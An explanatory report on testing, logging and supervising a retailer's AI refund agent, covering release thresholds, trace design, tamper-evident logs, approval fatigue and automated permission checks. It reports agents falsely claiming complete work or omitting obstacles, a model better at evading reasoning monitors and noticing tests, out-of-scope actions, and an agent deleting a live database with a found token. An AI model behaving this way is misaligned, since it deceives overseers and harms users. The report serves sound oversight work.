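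At 10,000 requests a month, 2,000 requests arrive in about six days. The agent would decide 1,400 of them. If it disagrees with the staff on 8% of those, a senior employee has to settle 112 requests, which costs $672 at 12 minutes each. The senior employee shouldn't know which decision was the agent's.

Staff and the agent may make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that a decision was right. Checking 100 of the agreements costs another $600. If the sample is random, errors are independent, and all 100 are correct, up to about 3% of the agreements could still be wrong. Staff make these mistakes too, so they don't make the agent worse than the staff.

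The agent must decide before it can see what the staff did. If an employee pays the refund first and the agent then looks up the order, their decisions will match because the agent saw the refund. This stage also can't show how customers would respond to the agent, such as whether they would dispute a refusal, because they receive only the employee's email.

### Releasing it to a small share of cases

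The agent can then handle 5% of requests, or 500 a month, on its own. The retailer should choose the customers at random, because staff would probably give the agent easy requests and make the results look too good. Choosing customers rather than requests means someone who writes twice gets the same treatment both times. The other 95% can later serve as a comparison group for calculating the return.

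The daily limit on refunds should shrink with the agent's share, from $14,000 to $700. Otherwise an attacker could steal as much from the trial as from the full service.

The agent would resolve about 350 of the 500 requests. The retailer should have someone decide each of these again from scratch, at a total cost of $2,100, because a quick $1 review was assumed to catch only half of the errors. It should also wait a few weeks before expanding the agent's use, since a customer who was wrongly refused may take that long to complain.

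### Should automated tests alone approve a release?

Some companies let an agent change live systems without human review if automated tests pass. In an August 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, 32% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents already allowed this for certain changes, and another 24% were building towards it within a year. The combined share was 56% in August, and Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that it was 75% in July.

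The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. If both surveys had used random samples of that size, the 19-point drop would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so it would be too large to be chance. But the respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and each month's group was separate, so the surveys can't show that any organisation changed its mind.

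A change in the mix of jobs, which Plumb considers as an explanation, doesn't account for the drop. Final decision-makers on AI purchases rose from 44% of the sample in July to 53% in August. In July, 88% of them were willing to rely on automated tests, a higher share than among other respondents, so having more of them in August should have raised the overall figure by about two points. But the share of these decision-makers willing to rely on automated tests fell to 61% in August.

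More worrying, the share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt testing software that quickly, so the August survey probably reached different kinds of companies. The 56% is a rough estimate for August, and the drop from 75% is weak evidence that trust in automated tests is falling.

In the same survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release said that an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers within the past 12 months. A company with one such failure in 50 releases would count towards that figure, so it doesn't show what share of tested agents fail. But it suggests that passing internal tests doesn't guarantee that an agent will work safely for customers.

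A person might need an hour or two to approve each new version of the refund agent, so the retailer would save almost nothing by skipping that step. A company whose agents make hundreds of small software changes a day would gain much more by skipping it.

### A release rule with thresholds

The retailer should write its release rule before it sees any results, because people who have spent months on an agent will be tempted to accept a score just below passing.

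The rule should separate two kinds of failure. A serious error is paying a customer money they aren't owed, refusing them money they are owed, or telling them something false. A forbidden action is an attempt to do something the agent must never do, such as sending a refund to a new account. The attempt counts even if the payment system blocks it.

Suppose the retailer will accept a serious error rate of up to 2%. If each error costs $100, the agent breaks even when its error rate is six percentage points above the staff's, before counting running costs and lost customers. At a 2% rate, the agent would make 140 serious errors a month. At $45 each, they would cost $6,300, compared with the $42,000 the agent saves in staff costs.

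| Stage | What the agent handles | Rule for going on | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past requests | 570 at random, about 400 decisions | At most 3 serious errors, no forbidden actions | $4,020 |
| Hard cases | 50, run eight times each | No forbidden actions; staff take any kind of request that fails more than once | $300 |
| Alongside staff | 2,000 new requests, about 1,400 decisions | At most 18 serious errors where it disagreed with staff, no forbidden actions | $1,272 |
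| Small share | 500 requests, about 350 decisions | At most 2 serious errors, no forbidden actions | $2,100 |

The total is $7,692, less than a fifth of one month's savings in staff costs. It includes the cost of reading the 400 traces but not the cost of the supervisors' time or the computing.

If errors are independent, an agent with a true serious error rate of 2% has only about a 4% chance of making three or fewer serious errors in 400 decisions. The retailer could be almost as strict with 150 decisions and no errors allowed, which would be cheaper. But a good agent with a true rate of 0.5% would pass the shorter test only 47% of the time, compared with 86% for the longer one. The longer test is worth the money if rejecting a good agent means weeks of unnecessary work.

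An agent that fails testing may still be usable for a narrower set of tasks. If most of a retail agent's errors involve damaged goods, for example, the retailer can send those requests to staff and retest the agent on the rest.

### Retesting after a change

The test results apply only to the version the retailer tested. A new model, a change to the instructions or a new tool can introduce errors in how the agent handles requests that the change was not meant to affect. For example, an instruction to be more generous about late deliveries might make the agent more generous with every request.

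After any of these changes, the retailer should rerun all past requests and hard cases. It already has the correct answers, so the main costs are computing and $600 for reading traces. It should compare the two versions case by case, because both might make three errors in 400 decisions but on different requests. A new model or payment tool also justifies another week alongside staff and a return to the 5% share. If the refund policy changes, the retailer has to update the expected answers first, or decisions that correctly follow the new policy will be counted as errors.

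Suppliers sometimes update a model without any action by the customer. The retailer should stay on the same model version if the supplier allows it. If not, the retailer can run 50 of the past requests every day and investigate any unusual result.

Repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. An agent with a 2% serious error rate has a 4% chance of passing the 400-decision test once, but about a one in three chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. Reusing the same requests is also a problem, because developers will adjust the instructions until the agent handles those particular requests well. The retailer should reserve a few hundred requests for the final test, keep them hidden from the developers, and replace them after each use.

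Retesting can also show that an agent is ready for more work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes regularly checking how well AI does a fixed set of real tasks. In its October round, Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The retailer can try each new model on the kinds of requests it currently sends to staff. If the agent starts to handle gift card orders reliably, the retailer can begin by giving it 5% of them.

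## Recording what an agent does

In testing, the retailer knows the correct decision for each request in advance. Once the refund agent handles real money, the retailer may hear of a mistake only weeks later, from an auditor or an angry customer, and has to work out from the trace what happened. Whoever does this may never have seen the agent before. A good trace lets such a stranger answer eight questions:

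1. Who asked for the task?
2. Which agent acted, and with which version of the model and instructions?
3. What did the agent read?
4. Which tool did it call, and with what values?
5. What came back?
6. Which rule or person allowed the action?
7. What changed?
8. What did it cost?

### A trace of one wrong refund

Suppose a customer changes their mind about a $45 kettle, sends it back unused and emails the retailer on 14 November. The retailer refunds unwanted goods only within 30 days of delivery, and the kettle arrived 40 days ago. The agent pays anyway, and an auditor notices in December. The trace starts with facts about the whole task:

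- **Task:** R-20417
- **Requested by:** customer C-881, by email
- **Agent:** refund agent, model version 4.1, instructions version 12
- **Computing:** 24,000 tokens, the pieces of text by which model suppliers charge

It then lists the eight tool calls.

| Time | Tool call and values | What came back | Allowed by | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Read email 5521 | "I've sent the kettle back unused. Please refund me." | Read access | Nothing |
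| 09:14:05 | Find the account for the sender's address | Customer C-881 | Read access | Nothing |
| 09:14:07 | Look up C-881's latest order | Order 30977: one kettle, $45, paid by card | Read access | Nothing |
| 09:14:09 | Look up the delivery of order 30977 | Delivered 5 October, return received 12 November | Read access | Nothing |
| 09:14:12 | Search the refund policy for "unused return" | Policy version 8: refund within 60 days of delivery | Read access | Nothing |
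| 09:14:18 | Pay $45 for order 30977 to the original card | Paid, reference P-6610 | Rule 3: up to $100 without approval | $45 left the retailer's account |
| 09:14:21 | Email C-881 to confirm the refund | Sent | Rule 5: only after payment | The customer has a written confirmation |
| 09:14:23 | Close the ticket with the note "Refund within policy" | Closed | Rule 6: only after the email | The ticket is closed |

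The auditor can work backwards from the payment. The amount matches the order, the money went to the original card, and $45 is below the limit, so the payment controls worked. The delivery date is also right. The fault is in the policy search, which returned version 8. Version 9 had cut the period from 60 days to 30 on 1 September, but nobody had removed the old version from the search tool.

The agent correctly applied an outdated document, so a better model or clearer instructions would probably not have prevented the mistake. The retailer should delete version 8 from the search tool. It can then search its traces for every refund since 1 September that relied on version 8 and came more than 30 days after delivery. If it finds 60 refunds at $45 each, the outdated document has cost $2,700.

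The auditor would have been stuck at some point if the trace had lacked any of its fields.

| Missing field | Question nobody could answer |
|---|---|
| Who asked | Did the request come from the account holder, an employee or another program? |
| Agent and versions | Did the mistakes begin when the retailer changed the model or the instructions? |
| What the agent read | Did the customer's email contain false claims or planted instructions? |
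| Tool and values | Did the agent enter the wrong order or amount? |
| What came back | Did the agent misapply the policy, or did the search return the wrong one? |
| Rule or person | Did the agent get around a limit, or did the limit allow the payment? |
| What changed | Did the $45 really leave the account, and in which payment? |
| Cost | Did the agent spend more on this request than the $6 that staff would have cost? |

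In the kettle case, leaving "what came back" out of the record would have done the most harm. The auditor would have thought the agent looked up the policy and then broke it, and the retailer might have spent weeks testing other models.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software from different companies a common format for records like this one. In its terms, a trace consists of spans, and each span covers one timed operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. Every span carries three identifiers: its own, that of the whole trace, and that of the span that started it. With these, a program can rebuild the task as a tree:

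- Refund agent handles task R-20417
  - Model chooses the next step
  - Tool looks up the delivery
  - Model chooses the next step
  - Fraud agent checks the customer
    - Model chooses the next step
    - Tool looks up earlier claims

The fraud agent in this tree might belong to another company. When the refund agent calls it, the retailer's software puts the trace identifier in the request header. The fraud company's software copies the identifier into its own spans and passes it on to any tool or agent it calls. The retailer can later collect all the spans with that identifier if the fraud company shares its own. If a program drops the identifier, later spans start a new trace with no link to the customer's email.

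OpenTelemetry has not finished its conventions for AI, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development". The project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 so that they could change on their own schedule. That repository had no official release by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog.

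The conventions have changed often. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists AI changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's supplier, so a monthly report that still counts records by the old name will miss newer records without showing an error. Version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools. Version 1.41 required the name of a tool-call span to include the tool's name. The project also stopped recording every message as a separate event, because long conversations produced so many events that they were hard to search.

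Two products can follow OpenTelemetry and still use different names for the same data. The project tells makers of software built on version 1.36 or earlier to keep their current format as the default and let users opt in to the newest one. An owner should therefore store the version number with each trace and check every report after an update.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends naming the record of a model call (a "span") after the operation and the model the software requested. If a supplier updates a model without changing its name, the span's name won't show the update.

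The conventions are still a better starting point than a private format, because they save the retailer from translating between its suppliers' records. According to Wang, the conventions cover model operations, token use, agent steps, MCP calls, message content and evaluation results. Most of the kettle trace fits under these headings, but the retailer has to add fields for the payment's reference number and the rule that allowed the payment.

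### Why the agent's own report is not enough

Agents usually finish by writing a short summary of their work, which is much quicker to read than a trace. For the kettle refund, the agent wrote "Refund within policy". This was false, although nothing the agent had read contradicted it.

Agents also leave things out of their reports that their records show. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that, in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. An obstacle might be a missing file that had blocked the work. On most other tests of whether they behave as intended, the new models did about as well as the earlier one. Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The comparison doesn't show how often a refund agent would leave something out, but it gives good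 reason not to assume that each new model reports its work more honestly than the last. OpenAI also had little commercial reason to publish an unflattering result about its products.

The refund agent could fail the same way if the courier's tracking page were down. It might pay the refund without a delivery date and close the ticket without mentioning the problem.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overstate the work they have done. The researchers gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files fitted into each model's working memory, and nobody had broken the tools or told the agents to cheat. The researchers then compared each final report with the record of tool calls.

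In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though seeing a single line unique to a file counted as reading it. Among the incomplete runs, 52.8% of the reports falsely claimed a complete review, 27.5% didn't mention the gap, and about a fifth admitted it. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

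The models failed to disclose unread files in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 left files unread, it falsely claimed a complete review 59% of the time and never just omitted the gap. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 10% of its incomplete runs but did not mention the gap in 66%. An owner who checks only for false statements would think Grok much more reliable than it was.

The reviews were long, and the models tested are no longer the latest. An agent handling a refund with eight tool calls has fewer chances to skip something. The researchers counted the unread files directly from the records, but they used another model to judge whether each report disclosed the gap.

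The rates are lower in ordinary use but still worrying. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. In a separate set of 339 claims, mostly ones that agents had withdrawn or corrected when users challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the work. One agent added code to create missing database tables and said the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every instruction because each began with a comment, and the user found out only when the same errors returned.

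The 37% includes claims that went beyond the evidence but may have been true. One researcher labelled the reports and another checked the labels, which is less reliable than two independent judgments. Still, the labels would have to be very wrong for such reports to be a safe substitute for a trace.

A model's written reasoning isn't a substitute either. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's safety tests, reports the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning in some tests. The model also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, so it may behave better in tests than in real use. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI internally monitors the full course of the work, including the reasoning.

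The software that runs the agent's tools should write the record, and the payment system should keep its own. The agent's account is also worth storing, labeled as the agent's, because it can reveal what the agent got wrong. A simple program can compare that account with the other records. If the agent writes in a ticket that it paid a refund, the payment system should have a matching reference number. If it writes that it checked the policy, the tool software's record should include the search.

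Claims in free text are harder to check, but a model can help if it has the records. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers gave it the same records and just asked whether the report contained any unfaithful claims.

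### How much to store

If the input and output of each tool call take up 20 kilobytes, or about 3,000 words, the refund agent's 80,000 calls produce 1.6 gigabytes a month. Some software saves the whole conversation again at every step, so the first call's text appears eight times in the record of one request. This repetition and the photos customers attach commonly make the total much larger.

| What the retailer stores | Per month | Per year |
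|---|---|---|
| Each call's text once, at 20 KB | 1.6 GB | 19 GB |
| The whole conversation again at each call | 7.2 GB | 86 GB |
| Photos of 3 MB with 3,000 of the requests | 9 GB | 108 GB |

At an assumed price of 3 cents per gigabyte a month, storing a year of repeated conversations and photos would cost about $6 a month. A service that indexes the logs for fast searching may charge far more, but even at $3 per gigabyte received, the basic 1.6 GB would cost less than $5 a month. The retailer therefore has no financial reason to replace the text with summaries. A summary such as "checked the return policy" would have hidden the cause of the mistaken kettle refund, and a summary written by the agent has the same weaknesses as its other reports.

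The retailer can store each version of the refund policy once and include in the trace only the version number and the passage the agent received. This reduces copying without losing any information.

### Personal data, retention and readers

Privacy is a better reason to store less. Customers' emails contain addresses and phone numbers, and a complaint about a kettle may describe a burned hand. A full trace copies all this into a second system with its own set of readers.

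The software should remove card numbers, passwords and access tokens before it writes a log entry, since anyone who finds a working token in the log can use it. Automatic filters find card numbers easily because they have a fixed format, but are much less reliable at finding sensitive details in ordinary sentences, such as "my neighbour at number 12 has a key".

The retailer can split each trace into two parts, one with the customers' own words and photos and the other with the task and order numbers, versions, tools, amounts, dates, rules and payment references. It might delete the first part after six months and keep the second for as long as it keeps the payment records, subject to any legal retention periods. An auditor who found the kettle refund after 11 months could no longer read the email but would still see policy version 8. How long the retailer keeps the first part should depend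 on how late complaints arrive, which it can learn from its past refunds.

A customer service supervisor dealing with a complaint needs one full trace, while developers can usually work with copies that leave out the customers' words. Someone other than the agent's owner should also read a sample of traces, because the owner has an interest in good results. The system should record who opened which trace, or an employee could browse customers' emails unnoticed.

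### Protecting the log from changes

If an agent can edit its own log, it, or an attacker who controls it, can erase the record of what it did. The program that runs the tools should therefore write to the log through an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them. The people who administer the agent should not also administer the log.

The program should write one log entry before it makes a payment and another afterwards. If it crashes in between, staff can see from the missing second entry which payment to check. If the log is unavailable, the agent can continue to look things up, but the payment tool should be disabled. Some customers will wait longer, but that is better than an unknown number of payments that nobody can explain.

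The retailer can also make changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if one character changes. Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it:

*fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n + fingerprint of entry n − 1)*

If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. An intruder with full control of the log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the retailer should send the latest fingerprint each hour to a system that the log's administrators can't access. The intruder could then change only the entries from the past hour without leaving evidence. The method can't show that an entry was true when it was written.

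Deleting personal data would break this chain if the customers' words were part of it. The retailer can instead store the words separately and put only their fingerprint in the chain. It should add a long random number to the words before calculating the fingerprint, and delete the number when it deletes the words. Otherwise someone could test guesses, such as every possible phone number, until one produced the same fingerprint.

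### How logs fail

Many logs are useless because nobody reads them. Storing the refund agent's traces costs a few dollars, but reading all 10,000 at three minutes each would take 500 hours and cost $15,000 a month. A random sample of 200 costs $300. It has an 87% chance of including at least one example of a mistake that affects 1% of requests, but only an 18% chance for a mistake that affects one request in 1,000. So the retailer should also search for known problems, such as traces that cite an outdated policy. The most urgent searches can become live alerts.

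Other logs are complete but spread across several companies. The model's supplier may record the model calls, the help-desk vendor the tickets and the bank the payments, each with its own identifiers, clock and deletion date. If two customers receive $45 within the same minute and the clocks differ by two minutes, nobody can reliably match the payments to the tickets. The retailer can prevent this by writing the task number into every ticket and payment. Before signing a contract, it should also ask each supplier how long the supplier keeps the records and whether the retailer can export them.

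The most common gap may be between the record of an action and the record of its result. The kettle trace ends when the agent closes the ticket, but the retailer may learn weeks later that the kettle came back damaged or that the customer disputed the amount. That information is recorded in the warehouse or card-payment system. Unless those systems also hold the task number or the payment reference, the retailer cannot tell how many of the agent's refunds were right, so it cannot calculate the cost per correct outcome.

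An owner can test for all of these failures in an afternoon. Someone who has never worked with the agent picks ten refunds from the bank statement and tries to explain each one within 15 minutes, using only the logs. The test has to start from the bank statement because a sample drawn from the logs would never include a refund that was never logged.

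## Supervising, stopping and correcting a running agent

A log lets the retailer explain a wrong refund, but only after the money has gone. A person or program has to step in before the payment to prevent the mistake, or notice it soon afterwards to stop the next one.

The retailer can supervise the agent in three ways. A person can approve each action in advance. A program called an automated action check can allow or block each tool call before it runs. Or the agent can act freely while people review samples of its work and respond to alerts.

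| Arrangement | Monthly cost for the refund agent | Delay | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every payment | Up to $7,000, at $1 each | Minutes, or until morning for requests that arrive at night | The reviewer approves without reading |
| An automated check decides on every tool call | About $400 for computing and $1,960 for the requests it blocks | A second or two | The check allows an action because nobody told it the limits |
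| People review samples and alerts | About $600 | None | The harm has already happened |

The computing cost is based on an assumed half a cent per check, and the delay is also an assumption. The $600 pays for reading 200 traces at $1.50 each and looking into 300 alerts at $1 each. None of these figures includes the cost of mistakes that get through, which can easily be more than the cost of supervision.

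### Why people approve without reading

People who receive many approval requests tend to stop examining them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, so they seem to think about plans but approve commands without examining them.

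Anthropic published these figures in August, when it replaced most approval requests with an automated check. It supported the change with an experiment for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even when approved.

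The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two blocked, and the remaining counts can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check stopped alone. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed the same. An employee who spends two minutes on each of the refund agent's payments would reach the 50th in under two hours.

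Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it gains if customers let the agent work without interruption. The testers were not working in their own codebases and had nothing to lose, so they were probably less careful than a developer whose own database was at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Even at four times the testers' rate, people at work would catch only 54%.

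A more serious limitation is that the planted commands were clearly dangerous, so a program could recognise them easily. Many harmful actions are harder to recognise. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approvals don't keep people safe but points out that 11% of the commands still got past the check. Willison would rather run agents without access to anything that could do harm.

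Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the automated check.

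This comparison is much weaker than the experiment. Suppose the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones. Then 10,000 manual sessions would include about 6 harmful ones and 10,000 automatic sessions about 7, which would reverse the result. Users also chose between manual and automatic approval themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), another Anthropic article, cites an engineer at the software company Gusto who says they check each call by hand when working on live systems. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual approval works well.

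A smaller experiment, independent of any vendor, also found that people approve too many actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action let 40% of these overreaching actions through and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

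In a second group, a model allowed the actions it considered safe and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven of the excessive actions, and participants approved 46% of them. Some participants may have wanted the lounge pass, so these approvals may not all have been mistakes. But an automated check achieves little if the person who receives its warnings approves the actions anyway.

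A third group wrote rules in advance and let through the most, about 60%. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Yan recruited part of this group separately, so its result is less reliable.

### Making approvals worth having

Many approval requests leave out what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

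Even a clear description of an action may not be enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the necessary information may lie outside the action itself. A $90 refund looks innocent unless the request also shows that the same household has had eight other refunds this month.

Sending more actions to a reviewer can also make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows this with a model of reviewers who tire. Suppose the refund agent makes ten wrong payments a week, and reviewing the 20 riskiest payments each day would cover six of them. Reviewers who see only those payments and catch half of the wrong ones stop three a week. If they have to review all of the day's payments, about 230, and become so tired that they catch only 17% of the wrong ones, they stop fewer than two a week. These numbers are invented, and the paper's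 results come from a model rather than from observing people, but the retailer can measure how many wrong payments its own reviewers catch.

It can do so by planting wrong refunds in the queue, as it should already do before raising the refund limit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting errors, rotating people between tasks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving. If the retailer plants 50 wrong refunds over a few months and reviewers catch 25, their true catch rate is probably between 36% and 64%. The payment system must block the planted refunds.

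The $100 limit above which staff approve refunds assumed that reviewers catch half of the wrong ones. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, a review would pay for itself only on refunds above about $370.

Reviewers may pay more attention if they have more to do than click. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an option in Amazon's agent software that returns control to a person, who can change the details of an action or add missing information. For example, a refund reviewer could enter the amount from the order record, and the system could compare it with the agent's figure.

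### What automated checks miss

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the company's check in unusual detail:

1. Calls that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder.
2. For every other call, a model gives a quick answer on whether to block it, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the call again and reasons in writing.
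4. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the tools' output, which may contain instructions hidden by an attacker.

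In tests published in March 2026, the full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 harmful actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

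Independent researchers found far more misses with deliberately vague requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 such tasks, and 81% of the actions that went too far were not blocked. One reason was that 37% of all actions that changed something were edits to files in the agent's project folder, which the checking model did not review. The retailer would have the same gap if it checked the payment tool but let the agent issue store credit unchecked.

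In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks in November on newer versions of three products. The permission checks approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the tools' output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files but didn't say whose, and the agent deleted a colleague's.

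Stating the limits cut miss rates on those 132 actions from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checks also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, they attempted no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

| Test | What the check had to catch | Share it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 harmful actions from real sessions | 17% |
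| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Actions that went beyond vague requests | 81% |
| Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026, Claude Code only | 24 actions that went beyond vague requests | 54% at first, 67% when repeated |
| The same, with limits stated | The same 24 actions | 8% |

The researchers took their limits from the benchmark's answer key, so the list was complete, but an owner's list will have gaps. The retailer might set its check to allow a refund only if the customer who wrote in placed the order, the amount is what that customer paid, and the warehouse has confirmed any return the policy requires.

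The check also needs enough information to apply those limits. A call to pay $45 for order 30977 doesn't show whose order it is. Yang, Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem with commands that cancelled computing jobs by number. Even with the limits stated, a standard version of the check missed 60% of the wrong cancellations, but it missed only 4% once it received the results of earlier lookups. Those results may contain text written by an attacker, so the retailer should give the check only the fields it needs, such as the customer number.

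Using a stronger model doesn't reliably fix a check. When *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested a stronger model in Claude Code's check, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but wrongly blocked actions rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. The model had refused to answer in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. The paper therefore proposes testing whether any change to a check blocks the forbidden actions, returns usable decisions, and still allows a fixed list of legitimate actions, such as routine refunds.

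### How many alarms are real

Suppose 8 of the refund agent's 80,000 monthly tool calls are harmful, and the retailer's check performs as Anthropic's did in March.

*false alarms = 79,992 × 0.4% ≈ 320*

*harmful calls caught = 8 × 83% ≈ 6.6*

Each month, the check raises about 327 alarms, of which 6 or 7 (about one in 49) are real, and misses one or two harmful calls. Anthropic's test included only 52 harmful actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. A check on refunds may also perform quite differently from one on programming commands.

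The share of real alarms depends heavily on what the retailer checks and how common the harm is.

| Case | False alarms | Harmful calls caught | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80,000 calls, 8 harmful | 320 | 6.6 | 1 in 49 |
| The same, with only the quick first stage | 6,800 | 7.5 | 1 in 910 |
| Only the 30,000 calls that change something | 120 | 6.6 | 1 in 19 |
| All 80,000 calls, 80 harmful | 320 | 66 | 1 in 6 |

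The quick stage alone wrongly blocks 8.5% of ordinary calls and misses 6.6% of harmful ones. Adding the second stage removes almost 6,500 false alarms a month and lets through less than one more harmful call. Skipping lookups cuts the false alarms by more than half if the 0.4% rate also holds for the remaining calls and all eight harmful calls are among them.

Handling the alarms also costs money. If staff take over every blocked request at $6 each, the cost is $1,960 a month, or about $295 for each harmful call caught. That is poor value for preventing a wrong $45 refund but may be very good value for keeping one customer's records from reaching another. Leaving out lookups lowers the cost to about $115 per harmful call caught.

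The retailer should have staff decide each blocked request afresh, as they do with the requests the agent passes on. Having them spend two minutes deciding whether to overrule each block looks cheaper, at $327 a month, but when 48 out of 49 alarms are false, staff will soon get into the habit of overruling them. If they upheld only 13.6% of the real alarms, they would stop less than one harmful call a month.

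After a false alarm, Claude Code usually only has to try another route. The retailer could allow one retry for lookups and mistyped values. It shouldn't allow retries on payments, because an agent that keeps trying variations of a wrong payment may get one past the check.

The number of alarms in a day can be more informative than any single alarm. The refund agent would set off about 11 false alarms a day. If these are independent, there will be 20 or more on only two or three days a year, so a day with that many alarms is a good reason to pause the agent and investigate.

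### Noticing problems afterwards

A random sample of traces will usually miss rare mistakes, so the retailer also needs automatic checks on every request. These could send an alert when a refund has no matching return, or when refunds in one hour total twice the usual amount.

After an alert, losses continue until someone notices it and stops the agent. If a fault makes the agent pay $100 every ten seconds, the retailer loses $600 a minute until the $14,000 daily limit stops the payments after about 23 minutes. If staff need five minutes to notice the alert and five more to stop the agent, the loss is $6,000. If they need half an hour altogether, the agent reaches the limit first, and using the stop button doesn't reduce the $14,000 loss.

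### A database deleted in nine seconds

Some damage happens too fast for anyone to stop. On 24 April 2026, the programming agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The agent was supposed to be working in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage.

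Railway, the company that hosted the database, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In it, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a delete command. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but it had decided that this was a reasonable step towards fixing something else.

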